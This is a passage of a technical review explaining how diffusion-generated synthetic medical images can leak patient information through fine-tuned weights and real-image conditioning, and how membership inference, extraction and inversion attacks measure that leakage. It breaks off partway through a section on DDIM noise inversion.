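# Privacy leakage from diffusion-generated training images conditioned on real images, and the inversion attacks that exploit it

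## How private images become synthetic training data

Synthetic training images are pictures produced by a generative model that developers use to train other models, alongside or in place of real photographs. Hospitals are particularly interested in them because privacy rules such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the American health-privacy law HIPAA restrict what patient data they may share. For example, a hospital may hold several thousand close-up photographs of skin lesions, each with a diagnosis, while researchers elsewhere need such photographs to build software that recognises melanoma. The hospital can train an image generator on its photographs and share the new lesion images it produces. None of the shared images is a photograph of a patient, but it is harder to determine whether they still reveal something about one.

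Kumarasinghe, Bui and Ghanbarzadeh (2026), in *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training*, carried out this procedure on a public archive. They trained a generator on 8,012 photographs of seven lesion types, produced 275,472 synthetic ones (about 34 for every real photograph) and published the whole set. Adding synthetic images to the real ones raised their main classifier's test score from 0.515 to between 0.555 and 0.587, depending on how they chose the images. The score is an average over the seven types that penalises missed lesions heavily. Fayyad, Bayasi and colleagues (2025), in *LesionGen*, report that classifiers trained only on their synthetic lesions were about as accurate as classifiers trained on real ones. *Diffusion-based Data Augmentation for Skin Disease Classification* (2023) reported much the same.

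Kumarasinghe and colleagues found no study that measures how often generators of such skin images reproduce their training photographs, and they took this gap as a reason to be careful. What a stranger could learn about a particular photograph depends on how the generator works and what the hospital publishes.

### How a diffusion model learns and draws

The generator in the skin-lesion project is a diffusion model, a type of network that learns to make pictures by learning to remove noise from them. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the recipe that much later work follows. It starts with a fixed procedure for ruining a picture. Write z_0 for the clean image, as a long list of pixel values, and ε for a list of the same length that holds only random (Gaussian) noise. The picture at noise level t is then

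z_t = √ā_t · z_0 + √(1 − ā_t) · ε

Here ā_t falls from nearly 1 at the first level to nearly 0 at the last. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 levels, and under their schedule the weight on the picture, √ā_t, is about 0.28 halfway and about 0.006 at the end. The picture is therefore still faintly present in the halfway version, but the last version is practically all noise.

Training repeats one exercise many times over. The computer picks a training image, picks a level t at random, draws some noise and mixes the two by the formula above. The neural network, which the formulas write as ε_θ with θ for its weights, receives the mixture and has to predict the noise. The training loss is the squared error of that prediction, averaged over images, levels and draws of noise:

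L = average of ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t)‖²

Predicting noise sounds remote from storing pictures, but the two are closely linked. Anyone who has z_t and a prediction of the noise also has a prediction of the clean image, because the mixing formula rearranges to

ẑ_0 = (z_t − √(1 − ā_t) · ε_θ(z_t, t)) / √ā_t

The error in the image is the error in the noise times a factor that depends only on t, so minimising one minimises the other, as *A Theoretical Perspective on DDPM* (2026) sets out. Each training step therefore teaches the network to restore one particular image from a noisy copy. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (2026) points to theoretical work showing that, for a network with enough capacity, the best solution to the objective can converge towards the training set itself rather than the wider population of images behind it. In the limit, such a model would generate only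 its training images. Working models stop short of that, and researchers have to measure how far short.

To draw a new image, the sampler begins with pure noise and works down through the levels. At each one it computes

z_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · (z_t − (1 − α_t)/√(1 − ā_t) · ε_θ(z_t, t)) + σ_t · n

where α_t is the ratio of ā_t to ā_{t−1}, n is fresh random noise and σ_t sets its size. In words, the sampler subtracts a small share of the predicted noise, rescales the result and stirs a little new noise back in, except at the final step, which adds none. Different noise gives a different picture, which is how 8,012 photographs can lead to 275,472 images. A later sampler, DDIM, can leave out the fresh noise, so that the starting noise alone fixes the picture; this is what makes noise inversion, working back from an image to its starting noise, practical. Some newer skin-lesion generators, *DermaFlux*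 (2026) among them, use rectified flows, a close relative of diffusion that mixes picture and noise along a straight line.

Running diffusion on raw pixels is slow and takes a lot of computation. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes a method that runs it on compressed images. An encoder E compresses an image x into a smaller grid of numbers, z_0 = E(x), and a decoder D turns such a grid back into an image. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8, a 512 by 512 pixel image becomes a 64 by 64 grid. Noising, training and sampling use the same formulas on the grid, and the decoder then produces the finished image in a single pass. Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, works this way. The compression does not protect privacy, because it is designed to preserve what a viewer can see. Anyone who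 has z_0 and the decoder can recover a close copy of the original image.

A hospital that wants images of a particular lesion has to condition the model, which means giving it an extra input that steers the output. In Rombach and colleagues' design, a separate encoder turns the condition (a label, a sentence, a layout map) into a list of vectors. Cross-attention layers inside the denoising network then let each region of the partly denoised image draw most on the vectors that match it best. The formula is softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V, where the queries Q come from the image, the keys K and values V come from the condition, and d is the length of the key vectors. The same formula works when the condition is a real photograph.

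Most systems strengthen the condition with classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training they blank out the condition at random, so that one network learns to predict the noise both with the condition c and without it. During sampling they combine the two predictions:

ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε_θ(z_t, c) − w · ε_θ(z_t)

With w = 0, the model follows the condition without guidance. Larger values push the picture further from what the model would have drawn without the condition, which improves individual pictures but reduces the variety among them. *A Review on Generative AI For Text-To-Image and Image-To-Image Generation* (2025), like many other papers, uses a scale s = 1 + w, so s = 1 means no guidance. The skin-lesion project sampled at s = 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. The arithmetic is the same whether c stands for the word "melanoma"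 or a summary of one patient's photograph, but with the summary, guidance pushes the picture more strongly towards that photograph.

### Fine-tuning a public model

Few hospitals have enough images to train a large generator from scratch. Instead, they usually fine-tune a public model, which means taking one already trained on millions of images and continuing its training on their private ones. Fayyad and colleagues did this with captions that describe lesions in dermatological terms.

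Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a popular way to fine-tune a public model with modest computing resources. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method for language models. A neural network consists largely of big tables of weights. LoRA freezes each chosen table W_0 and learns only a correction, W = W_0 + BA, where B and A are thin matrices that share a small inner dimension r, the rank. A table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns holds a million numbers, while its correction at rank 4 holds 8,000. B starts at zero, so training starts from the unaltered public model. Hu and colleagues cut the file for one adapted version of GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

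In a hospital's LoRA model, the matrices A and B hold all the information that fine-tuning extracted from the patients' photographs. Publishing the file that contains them therefore releases the part of the generator that matters for privacy. The file's small size offers little reassurance, because a few megabytes can hold dozens of compressed photographs.

### What the hospital can release, and to whom

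*SoK* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of privacy in synthetic images, describes a pipeline in which private images train a generator, the generator produces synthetic images, and the synthetic images train a classifier. The hospital can publish the generator, the synthetic images or the classifier. The adversary is anyone who obtains the published item and tries to learn about the private images behind it, such as a curious researcher, an insurer or a relative. What the adversary can do depends heavily on which item is published.

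| Release | What the adversary holds | What the adversary can do |
|---|---|---|
| Generator, with its weights | The full model and control over its random noise | Produce images without limit, and compute the model's error on a suspected photograph at any noise level |
| Generator, through a query service | The power to send prompts and collect images | Produce many images and look for repeats or near-copies |
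| Synthetic images | A fixed set of pictures | Measure how close a suspected photograph lies to its nearest synthetic neighbours |
| Classifier | A model that names a diagnosis | Check whether the classifier is unusually sure about a suspected photograph; with the weights, inspect its gradients too |

Chung and colleagues distinguish between adversaries who have no data of their own, those who have similar images from elsewhere, and those who already know that certain images were in the private set and others were not. They run their own tests under the last assumption, which is the hardest on the defender. Although the setting sounds artificial, it gives a sensible upper estimate of the leakage, which matters because a hospital cannot recall a published dataset if a better-informed adversary appears later.

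Each product of the pipeline should contain no more information about the private photographs than the one before it, because whoever holds the generator can produce synthetic images, and whoever holds those images can train a classifier. Measured risk does not always follow this order. Chung and colleagues found that on chest X-rays, for some generators, the synthetic images leaked less to their attacks than the classifiers did. Since anyone holding the images could have trained such a classifier, the finding is better read as a limit of the attacks on images than as proof that images are safer.

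Private photographs can enter the pipeline more than once. In the skin-lesion benchmark, the final classifiers were trained on the 8,012 real photographs as well as the synthetic ones, so releasing those classifiers would expose the real photographs directly. Private photographs can also enter during generation, when a real photograph steers each new image. A hospital could therefore use a public generator that was never trained on patient data and still publish images that carry its patients' details. *Classifier-Derived Guidance for Diffusion-Based Medical Dataset Distillation*, which proposes sharing small synthetic datasets in place of medical scans, calls for separate privacy assessments of access to the images and access to the model's parameters. An assessor also has to ask which private images were used at each stage.

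### Two routes out: weights and conditioning

Weight leakage occurs when a generator reveals information that it stored in its parameters during training or fine-tuning. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) gives a well-known example. Stable Diffusion's training set contained a captioned portrait of Ann Graham Lotz, a public figure. Prompted with only her name, the model generated almost exactly that portrait, at a distance of 0.031 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. The prompt contained no image, so the portrait came from the weights. Medical image generators also leak training data this way. In *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2025) trained models on CT, MRI and X-ray images and classed 68.7% of the synthetic images, on average, as copies of patient data.

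Conditioning leakage occurs when information about a source image, the real photograph used to guide generation, reaches the synthetic image through the conditioning input. It can occur without memorisation. *Augmenting medical image classifiers with synthetic data from latent diffusion models* (2023) describes 458,920 synthetic skin images, some of them made from reference photographs. In one method, the model redrew the centre of the reference photograph and then its surroundings, replacing every pixel, yet the results stayed close to their references. In a numerical summary of image content, the mean distance between a synthetic image and its own reference was 0.084, compared with 0.242 between two random real photographs and 0.241 between a synthetic image and a random real one.

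Those figures show that information passes from the reference to the synthetic image, but not that the information is private. A melanoma on dark skin resembles other melanomas on dark skin, so part of the closeness may reflect the shared condition and skin tone. A fairer comparison would be with other photographs of the same disease on similar skin. The individual patient's privacy depends on instance-level information, which is specific to one image or person rather than common to the class.

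Weight leakage and conditioning leakage call for different precautions because they put different images at risk. Weight leakage threatens everyone whose photograph was in the training set, even if it was never used for conditioning. Conditioning leakage threatens only the source images, but it occurs even if the generator was never trained on them. A pipeline that fine-tunes on private photographs and then conditions on them has both risks.

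### What an adversary tries to learn

The mildest attack is membership inference, in which an adversary who already has a photograph tries to determine whether it was in the private dataset. Nasr and colleagues call this a mild breach, which is fair for pictures of cats and cars. But if the dataset consists of melanoma patients, learning that a neighbour's photograph was in it reveals the neighbour's diagnosis.

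Extraction goes further, because the adversary recovers a training image from the generator without having had it beforehand, as with the Lotz portrait. Nasr and colleagues use a deliberately strict rule, counting an extraction as successful only if the result is almost identical to a training image. They did not count a recognisable generated picture of Barack Obama because it matched no single training photograph.

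A reconstruction attack is an attempt to rebuild a private image from released synthetic images, embeddings (vectors that a network computes to summarise an image), gradients or a model. Nasr and colleagues use the term only for attacks in which the adversary has part of an image and wants the rest. The broader definition suits conditioning leakage better because the adversary often starts with only the synthetic image.

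An adversary may try to infer facts about a person instead of reconstructing their image. Attribute inference reveals an unknown feature of a known person, such as their age or a disease. Identity inference reveals a person's name, or at least links to another photograph of them. Removing names from files does not prevent identity inference. *Exploring the potential of generative artificial intelligence in medical image synthesis* notes that medical images carry identifying information in the pixels themselves: a brain MRI can include the patient's face, and an X-ray can show distinctive anatomy. A synthetic image can reveal a person's identity through such features without reproducing a photograph.

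### Why average scores mislead

Researchers most often measure leakage with membership inference attacks, and the choice of score matters a great deal. An attack on the 8,012 skin photographs might recognise one member in a hundred with certainty and guess on everybody else. Tested on equal numbers of members and non-members, it would be right 50.25% of the time. A reader who saw only that figure would think the dataset was safe, even though the attack had identified about 80 patients with certainty.

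Researchers therefore report the true positive rate (TPR) at a low false positive rate (FPR). They set the attack's threshold so that it wrongly flags only a small fixed share of non-members, say 0.1%, and then report the share of true members that it identifies. Blind guessing would identify 0.1% of members, and the imaginary attack above would identify about 1%.

Even this score can understate the risk to some individuals if the test covers only ordinary images. People with unusual images are most at risk, because a model can learn common cases from many examples but has to store unusual ones more or less individually. In the skin-lesion training set, 5,364 photographs show common moles and 92 show dermatofibromas, the rarest class, so the dermatofibroma images are probably easier to identify. To measure the worst case, auditors plant canaries, which are deliberately unusual or mislabelled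 examples, and test whether an attack can find them.

Zhao and Zhang (2025) ran such an audit in *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?*, using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They gave wrong labels to the 500 images they meant to test. For each method of training on synthetic data, they trained 32 models, known as shadow models, and included each of the 500 images in the private data of 16 of them. The attack could then compare how models behave on the same image with and without it in their private data.

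In one comparison, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the private images, generated synthetic images from it and trained classifiers on the result. The classifiers leaked membership when the images came from image-to-image generation, which starts from a partly noised real image. When the images came from text prompts alone, the attack did little better than guessing. This suggests that conditioning on real images is the main source of leakage in this pipeline. However, image-to-image generation keeps each source image's label, even when it is wrong, whereas generation from text does not depend on those labels. Some of the improvement therefore comes from losing the wrong labels that made the canaries conspicuous.

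### Differential privacy in brief

Differential privacy (DP) mathematically limits what any attack could achieve, whereas an audit shows only what one attack achieved. A procedure satisfies DP if, for any two datasets that differ in one person's data and any set of possible results, the probability of a result in that set under one dataset is at most e^epsilon times the probability under the other, plus delta. Epsilon, the privacy budget, is unrelated to the noise ε in the diffusion formulas, and delta is a very small allowance for failure. The definition directly caps membership inference, since TPR cannot exceed e^epsilon times FPR, plus delta. With epsilon at 1 and a negligible delta, no attack can identify more than about 0.27% of members at an FPR of 0.1%.

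The standard way to train a neural network under this limit is DP-SGD. At each step, the algorithm computes a separate gradient for each example (how that example would change the weights), clips it to a maximum length to limit its influence, and adds random noise to the sum before updating the weights. The noise usually reduces accuracy.

How well the guarantee protects a patient depends on whether it applies to each image or each patient, and on when the patient's photographs are used. The public skin-lesion archive contains repeated photographs of the same lesion, and if a patient contributed five, a per-image guarantee is weaker than a per-patient one. DP-SGD covers only what the generator learned in training, so the guarantee does not extend to a private photograph used to steer the finished generator.

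## How a real image steers generation, and how much of it gets through

A hospital that uses a patient's photograph to steer an already trained generator needs to know how much of the photograph will appear in the images it publishes. That amount depends on what the hospital computes from the photograph and where the result enters the generator. Developers accept the risk of leakage because classifiers trained on images generated from class names alone tend to perform poorly.

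In this example, the source image is a close-up of a melanoma on a patient's forearm. It also shows the edge of a tattoo and, beside the lesion, a paper ruler on which a nurse has written a hospital number. The table lists six inputs a developer could compute from the image, roughly in order of how much instance-level information they can carry.

| Input | Where it enters the generator | What can reach the synthetic image |
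|---|---|---|
| Class label | Cross-attention, or a vector added inside the network | The diagnosis |
| Caption written from the photograph | Cross-attention, as text | Whatever the caption mentions, such as the forearm, the tattoo or the ruler |
| Average embedding of a class | Cross-attention, beside the text | What the class has in common, with a faint trace of each photograph |
| Embedding of this photograph | Cross-attention, or the input that tells the network the noise level | Overall content and style, such as skin tone, colouring and the kind of scene |
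| Edge, depth or segmentation map | A second copy of part of the network | Outlines and layout; with edges, possibly the tattoo's design and the handwriting |
| Partly noised photograph | The starting point of sampling | Colour and layout at high strength, nearly everything at low strength |

The order is only approximate. An outline of the lesion reveals less than an embedding of the whole photograph, and a heavily noised photograph can reveal less than a detailed caption.

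### Labels, captions and class averages

A label passes on very little information about the real image. Choosing one of seven lesion types takes log₂ 7, or about 2.8, bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Patients with the same diagnosis share a label, and the hospital normally publishes it with the synthetic image.

Captions carry more information because each describes one photograph. In *Your Image Generator Is Your New Private Dataset*, Resmini, Lomurno and colleagues (2025) used the captioning model BLIP-2 to describe every real image in up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words). They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the captioned images, then used the captions as prompts to generate up to 20 times as many synthetic images as real ones. A token from a vocabulary of about 50,000 carries a little under 16 bits, so 20 tokens carry at most about 310. Ordinary English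 carries far less because much of it is predictable. Still, 30 bits are enough to single out one image in a billion, so even a short caption can be distinctive.

For *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe each real image in two or three sentences. One caption includes details as specific as a golden retriever's collar, the paw print on its tag and the falling snow behind it, and another gives the colours of both players' clothes in a rugby tackle. A caption of the forearm could just as easily mention the tattoo, or even transcribe the hospital number.

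Text is much worse at conveying texture than shape. Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained one type of classifier on depth maps, which contain only shapes, and another that could see only patches of 9 by 9 pixels and so had to rely on texture. Detailed captions made the synthetic images more useful for learning shapes but barely helped with textures. In their survey *Image Editing with Diffusion Models*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) likewise note that text may lack the precision to convey structure or detail. A caption can therefore put a tattoo on the synthetic forearm, but the generator has to invent most of its design.

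Developers can also break the link between a caption and its diagnosis. In *Beyond Objects*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) extracted short descriptions of the background and pose from each real image, then attached them to classes at random when generating. The forearm and its tattoo might end up in a picture of a harmless mole. The researchers wanted to stop the generator from associating a class with an irrelevant background, and did not test privacy. Each background stays paired with the pose from the same photograph, so part of the original description is preserved.

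Averaging also dilutes a photograph's influence. Many systems use embeddings from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. *Real-Fake* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) averaged the CLIP embeddings of randomly chosen images from a class and fed the mean, along with the text, into Stable Diffusion's cross-attention layers. Averaging protects patients with rare conditions least, because their classes contain fewer photographs. If a hospital averaged every photograph in a class of the skin-lesion set, each of the 5,364 common moles would have a weight of about 0.02%, and each of the 92 dermatofibromas about 1.1%.

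In *Private Training & Data Generation by Clustering Embeddings*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) group CLIP embeddings into clusters, estimate each cluster's mean and spread, sample new embeddings from those estimates and decode them into images. They add noise to the estimates to satisfy differential privacy. Without that noise, if a photograph were unusual enough to form its own cluster, the cluster's mean would be the photograph's exact embedding.

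### The embedding of a single photograph

An embedding of one photograph passes on far more, because nothing dilutes it. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) describes unCLIP, an OpenAI system whose decoder turns a CLIP image embedding back into a picture. According to *Scene Graph Conditioning in Latent Diffusion* (2023), the embedding enters the network both as four extra tokens beside the text and as a vector added to the noise-level embedding. Running the decoder again with different noise gives another variation on the same photograph. Ramesh and colleagues report that the variations preserve the photograph's meaning and style, while details missing from the embedding change. This route therefore cannot leak what CLIP discards, but CLIP's developers did not choose what to discard with privacy in mind.

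IP-Adapter adds the same ability to an existing text-to-image generator. *IP-Adapter* (2023) introduced it as an add-on of about 22 million parameters with its own cross-attention for images, so the base generator does not need retraining. *Exploring Textual Semantics Diversity for Image Transmission in Semantic Communication Systems* (2025) gives the formula that combines the two:

Z = Z_text + λ · Z_img

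Z_text and Z_img are the outputs of the text and image cross-attention, and λ sets the weight of the photograph. At λ = 0 the system is an ordinary text-to-image model. Lowering λ weakens the photograph's influence but puts no provable limit on how much information gets through, because the complete embedding still enters the network at any λ above zero. A 768-number embedding at 16 bits per number takes up more than 12,000 bits, which is a measure of storage rather than leakage but leaves plenty of room for instance-level detail.

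One synthetic image can also draw on two patients. Boudier, Manganelli and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Synthetic Data Generation with Dual IP-Adapter Guidance*, steer each image towards a real photograph of the target class and away from a real photograph of a similar class. They extend classifier-free guidance to do so:

ε̂ = ε(z_t) + w_text · [ε(z_t, text) − ε(z_t)] + w₊ · [ε(z_t, text, im₊) − ε(z_t, text)] − w₋ · [ε(z_t, text, im₊, im₋) − ε(z_t, text, im₊)]

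Here im₊ is the photograph to imitate, im₋ is the one to avoid, and the weights w set how strongly each one steers generation. A hospital using this method would need to count both photographs as source images, since the one to avoid also shapes the result. The method randomly crops and rotates the photographs before using them, which shifts the layout but does not necessarily hide a distinctive mark.

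The information an embedding keeps depends on the network that computes it. Face generators often use embeddings from face-recognition networks, which are designed to preserve identity. Other methods optimise a separate embedding for each photograph until the generator reproduces that photograph, which can preserve much more of it than a single pass through CLIP.

### Edges, depth and other maps

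A spatial map gives the generator the position of everything it shows. *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2023) introduced ControlNet, which steers Stable Diffusion with edges, depth, body pose or segmentation (a map that marks which pixels belong to which object). ControlNet freezes the original network and trains a copy of its encoding layers that takes the map as input. The copy's output feeds into the original decoding layers through connections whose weights start at zero, so the copy has no effect when training begins and gains influence gradually. *Ultrasound Image Generation using Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) applies ControlNet to medical scans. Users supply a segmentation mask from an existing database and can generate several scans that match it.

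Wang and colleagues describe such maps as "sparse structural information". They omit colour and surface texture but can specify shapes precisely. An edge detector run on the forearm photograph would trace the tattoo and might trace the handwriting on the ruler, and the generator could then redraw both. A segmentation mask of the lesion would contain only its outline. Even an outline can identify someone, though. The pattern of blood vessels in the retina is a biometric, so a vessel mask alone could identify the patient.

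A 512 by 512 pixel binary edge map takes 262,144 bits before compression. Real edge maps compress well below that, but they can still hold much more information than a caption, and the generator receives them without noise.

### Starting from a partly noised photograph

Image-to-image generation needs no extra layers. The developer adds noise to the compressed source image up to some level t and starts the sampler there. The strength is the fraction of the noising process applied, so a strength of 0.5 in a model with 1,000 noise levels means starting at level 500.

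*SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method to turn crude coloured strokes into realistic pictures. The noise hides the strokes' unnatural edges but preserves their overall arrangement, and the sampler fills in the rest. More noise made the results more realistic but less like the input. For reasonable inputs, starting between 0.3 and 0.6 of the way through the process worked well.

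They also proved a limit on how far the output can stray from the input. For a version of diffusion that adds noise without shrinking the picture, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖x − x′‖² ≤ σ² · (C·σ² + d + 2√(−d · log δ) − 2 log δ)

where x is the source image, x′ is the output, σ is the size of the added noise, d is the number of pixel values and C caps the size of the network's output. As σ falls, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero. A developer who chooses a low strength therefore has a mathematical assurance that the synthetic image will resemble the patient's photograph, which is the opposite of a privacy guarantee.

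Low strengths are common when classes look alike, because heavy noise would erase the features that distinguish them. Boudier and colleagues note that DISEF, a rival method, needs very low strengths on such datasets and produces images "overly close to the originals", which they consider a weakness in the training data. Skin lesions pose a similar problem, since the features that separate a melanoma from a mole are often small.

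Compression removes some fine detail even without noise. Adamkiewicz and colleagues passed real images through Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder, with no diffusion in between, and trained classifiers on the results. Accuracy fell only from 73.0% to 70.5%. When they filtered the images to leave only fine detail, accuracy fell from 51.6% to 37.6%. Small handwriting may therefore become hard to read, but a tattoo or a scar would probably survive.

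### A ceiling on what image-to-image generation passes on

Because the added noise is random and its size is known, we can calculate an upper limit on how much information gets through. The calculation here is original and combines two standard results from information theory with Stable Diffusion's published noise schedule, but it has not been tested by experiment.

By the data processing inequality, processing a signal cannot add information about its source. If neither the prompt nor the weights contain anything from the source image, the output of image-to-image generation depends on that image only through z_t, so it cannot reveal more about the image than z_t does.

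The second result concerns signals hidden in Gaussian noise. If the numbers in the compressed image have a variance of 1, which Stable Diffusion's scaling roughly ensures, the mixing formula for z_t gives a signal-to-noise ratio of ā_t/(1 − ā_t). A number with signal-to-noise ratio S carries at most ½ log₂(1 + S) bits, which here simplifies to −½ log₂(1 − ā_t). For D numbers, the limit is

information in the output about the source image ≤ −(D/2) · log₂(1 − ā_t)

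Neighbouring values in a real image are correlated, which can only reduce the total, so the limit still holds.

Stable Diffusion v1's 64 by 64 grid has four channels, so D is 16,384. *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the model's noise schedule: β_t = (√0.00085 · (1 − i) + √0.012 · i)², where i rises from 0 to 1 over the 1,000 levels. ā_t is the product of 1 − β over all levels up to t.

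| Strength | Weight on the source image, √ā_t | Ceiling per number (bits) | Ceiling for the whole image (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.81 | about 13,300 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.23 | about 3,800 |
| 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.042 | about 690 |
| 1.0 | 0.068 | 0.0034 | about 55 |

Thirteen bits are enough to pick out one of the 8,012 skin photographs, and 30 are enough to pick out one image in a billion. This calculation alone does not rule out identification at any of these strengths, even 1.0.

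Lin and colleagues showed that Stable Diffusion's noise schedule never quite erases the source image, which is why 55 bits can get through even at full strength, when the sampler is supposed to start from pure noise. Coarse information survives, such as the average of each of the grid's four channels. Averaging the 4,096 numbers in a channel shrinks the noise 64-fold, to about 0.016, while a channel average of 1 still contributes 0.068. The model learned in training to use this remnant, so the source image's overall brightness can carry over. *Exploiting the Signal-Leak Bias in Diffusion Models* (2023) notes that many other latent diffusion models use the same schedule.

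Small implementation choices considerably change the ceiling on how much of the real image gets through. Lin and colleagues found that common samplers skip the last noise level, and one that takes ten steps starts at level 901 instead of 1,000. An image-to-image program built on such a sampler would pass on up to about 170 bits at a nominal strength of 1.0. Under the schedule that Ho and colleagues used, the same grid would pass on less than half a bit. Lin and colleagues propose rescaling the schedule so that the last level contains no signal, which would bring the ceiling at full strength to exactly zero. They wanted the model to be able to draw very bright and very dark pictures, but the change would also benefit privacy.

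Generating several images from one photograph also raises the limit on how much they can reveal about it. Each image starts from fresh noise, so an adversary can average some of the noise away by combining them. With k images, the signal-to-noise ratio is k times as large. Ten synthetic images at strength 0.75 could together reveal up to about 5,600 bits, compared with 690 for one.

These figures are upper limits, and the actual leak may be much smaller. Many of the bits may describe skin tone or lesion shape, which other patients share, and the sampler may lose other bits. The limits are averages over photographs, so an unusual photograph could reveal more than a typical one. They leave out anything that reaches the output through a caption or fine-tuned weights.

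How the starting point is made also matters. *The Blessing of Randomness* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes two methods: adding random noise to the photograph, or running a deterministic sampler backwards from it. The ceiling applies only to the first, because the second adds no randomness to obscure the photograph. The paper also proves that when the starting point does not match what the model expects, a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step reduces the mismatch, while a deterministic one preserves it. The paper is about image quality, but this result suggests that fresh noise also removes more of the source image.

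### Why developers still use real images

Images generated from class names alone often make poor training data, and newer generators can be worse than older ones. Adamkiewicz and colleagues tested thirteen open text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025. They used each model to generate 500 images for each of 200 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained a classifier on the results. On real test photographs, a classifier trained on real images scored 73.0%. Classifiers trained on generated images scored 45.5% with Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022), 19.3% with Flux-dev (2024) and 9.9% with Qwen-Image (2025).

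The newer models draw more attractive pictures but less varied ones. Given only a class name, they tend to put one clear object in the centre of a plain or blurred background. The classifier trained on Qwen-Image's pictures recognised 97.9% of new pictures from the same model, so it had learned the synthetic images well, but they did not resemble real images closely enough. Adamkiewicz and colleagues measured this resemblance as coverage, the share of real images that have at least one synthetic image close by. Captions written from real photographs raised both coverage and accuracy. For the models that gained most from captions, accuracy fell when the researchers used only 100 captions per class and drew five images from each, so captioning more photographs helped these models.

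The researchers call captions from real images a best case that is usually impractical, because a developer making a fully synthetic dataset normally has no originals to describe. A hospital does have the originals and could benefit, but the privacy risk would fall on its patients.

Starting from a noised photograph improves accuracy substantially, even without fine-tuning. Yuan and colleagues tested each part of their method on 100 ImageNet classes (ImageNet100). Stable Diffusion without fine-tuning gave 66.0% accuracy when it started from pure noise and 76.3% when it started from real images at strength 0.75. Fine-tuning alone gave 73.3%, and adding the class-average embedding raised that to 74.0%. The complete method reached 80.0%, compared with 86.3% for real data. The noised photographs carry at most 690 bits per image, yet starting from them added about ten points, which suggests that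 useful training data does not require a close copy of each photograph.

Some of the best results from training classifiers on synthetic images alone have come from conditioning the generator on embeddings of individual photographs. In *Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Models for Guided Training Data Generation*, Karthikeyan, Unger and Eilertsen (2026) trained a generator from scratch on about 130,000 ImageNet100 photographs, conditioning it on an embedding of each one from DINOv2, a network that learns to summarise images without labels. Classifiers trained on the synthetic images reached 79.26% accuracy, compared with 77.26% for real photographs and at most 68.5% for images generated from class labels. Reaching 79.26% required four times as many synthetic images as real ones, made by reusing the photographs' embeddings with new noise. With equal numbers, the synthetic images gave only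 69.40%. The researchers mention medical imaging as a use but do not measure leakage, which could come from the embeddings and from the generator's weights.

The advantage of image conditioning is less clear when few photographs are available. Boudier and colleagues gave their method 16 real photographs per class on ten datasets and trained on real and synthetic images together. Their method averaged 85.23% accuracy, against 84.76% for DataDream, which fine-tunes the generator instead of using image prompts, and 80.22% for the best method without synthetic images. Image prompts avoided the fine-tuning but improved accuracy over DataDream by only about half a point.

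Yang and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. Their fine-tuned generator, using shuffled background and pose captions, averaged 78.49% across four datasets with five real photographs per class. Two older methods that rely on reference photographs, RealGuidance and DA-Fusion, averaged 71.52% and 71.04% with the same version of Stable Diffusion, barely above the 70.97% from real photographs alone. The comparison does not isolate the effect of image conditioning, because neither older method fine-tunes the generator as thoroughly.

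Resmini and colleagues conditioned generation only on captions, and their synthetic data matched or beat real data on several of ten datasets. However, they also fine-tuned the generator on the real images and labelled the synthetic ones with a classifier trained on the real images, so private information could still reach the released data through either step. A hospital could therefore produce useful data without using patients' photographs as direct inputs, but it would probably have to fine-tune the generator on them.

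## Diffusion inversion: from an image back to its noise or its condition

The embeddings described so far come from a single pass of a photograph through a network such as CLIP. A developer can also search for an input that makes the generator reproduce the photograph. Researchers use the name diffusion inversion for two such operations. Noise inversion keeps the condition fixed and searches for the starting noise. Condition inversion searches for a conditioning vector that reproduces the photograph, or something close to it, from any starting noise.

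Either way, a patient's photograph becomes a list of numbers. Anyone who has the numbers and the public generator can turn them back into a picture, though a hospital might treat them as harmless because they look meaningless.

### Running the sampler backwards

Noise inversion grew out of photo editing. To change one thing in a real photograph with a generator, an editor first needs an input that reproduces the whole photograph. The usual starting point is DDIM, the sampler that adds no fresh noise. At each level it estimates the clean image ẑ_0, then mixes that estimate with the predicted noise at the next level down:

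z_{t−1} = √ā_{t−1} · ẑ_0 + √(1 − ā_{t−1}) · ε_θ(z_t, t)

Nothing here is random, so it should be possible to run the step in reverse. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Model-Based Image Editing*, rearrange it to give the noisier image in terms of the cleaner one:

z_t = √ā_t · (z_{t−1} − √(1 − ā_{t−1}) · ε_θ(z_t, t)) / √ā_{t−1} + √(1 − ā_t) · ε_θ(z_t, t)

The equation is exact, but z_t appears on both sides because the network predicts the noise from z_t. DDIM inversion uses the prediction at z_{t−1} instead, assuming that neighbouring levels are nearly alike. Each step therefore adds a small error, and the errors accumulate on the way to pure noise.

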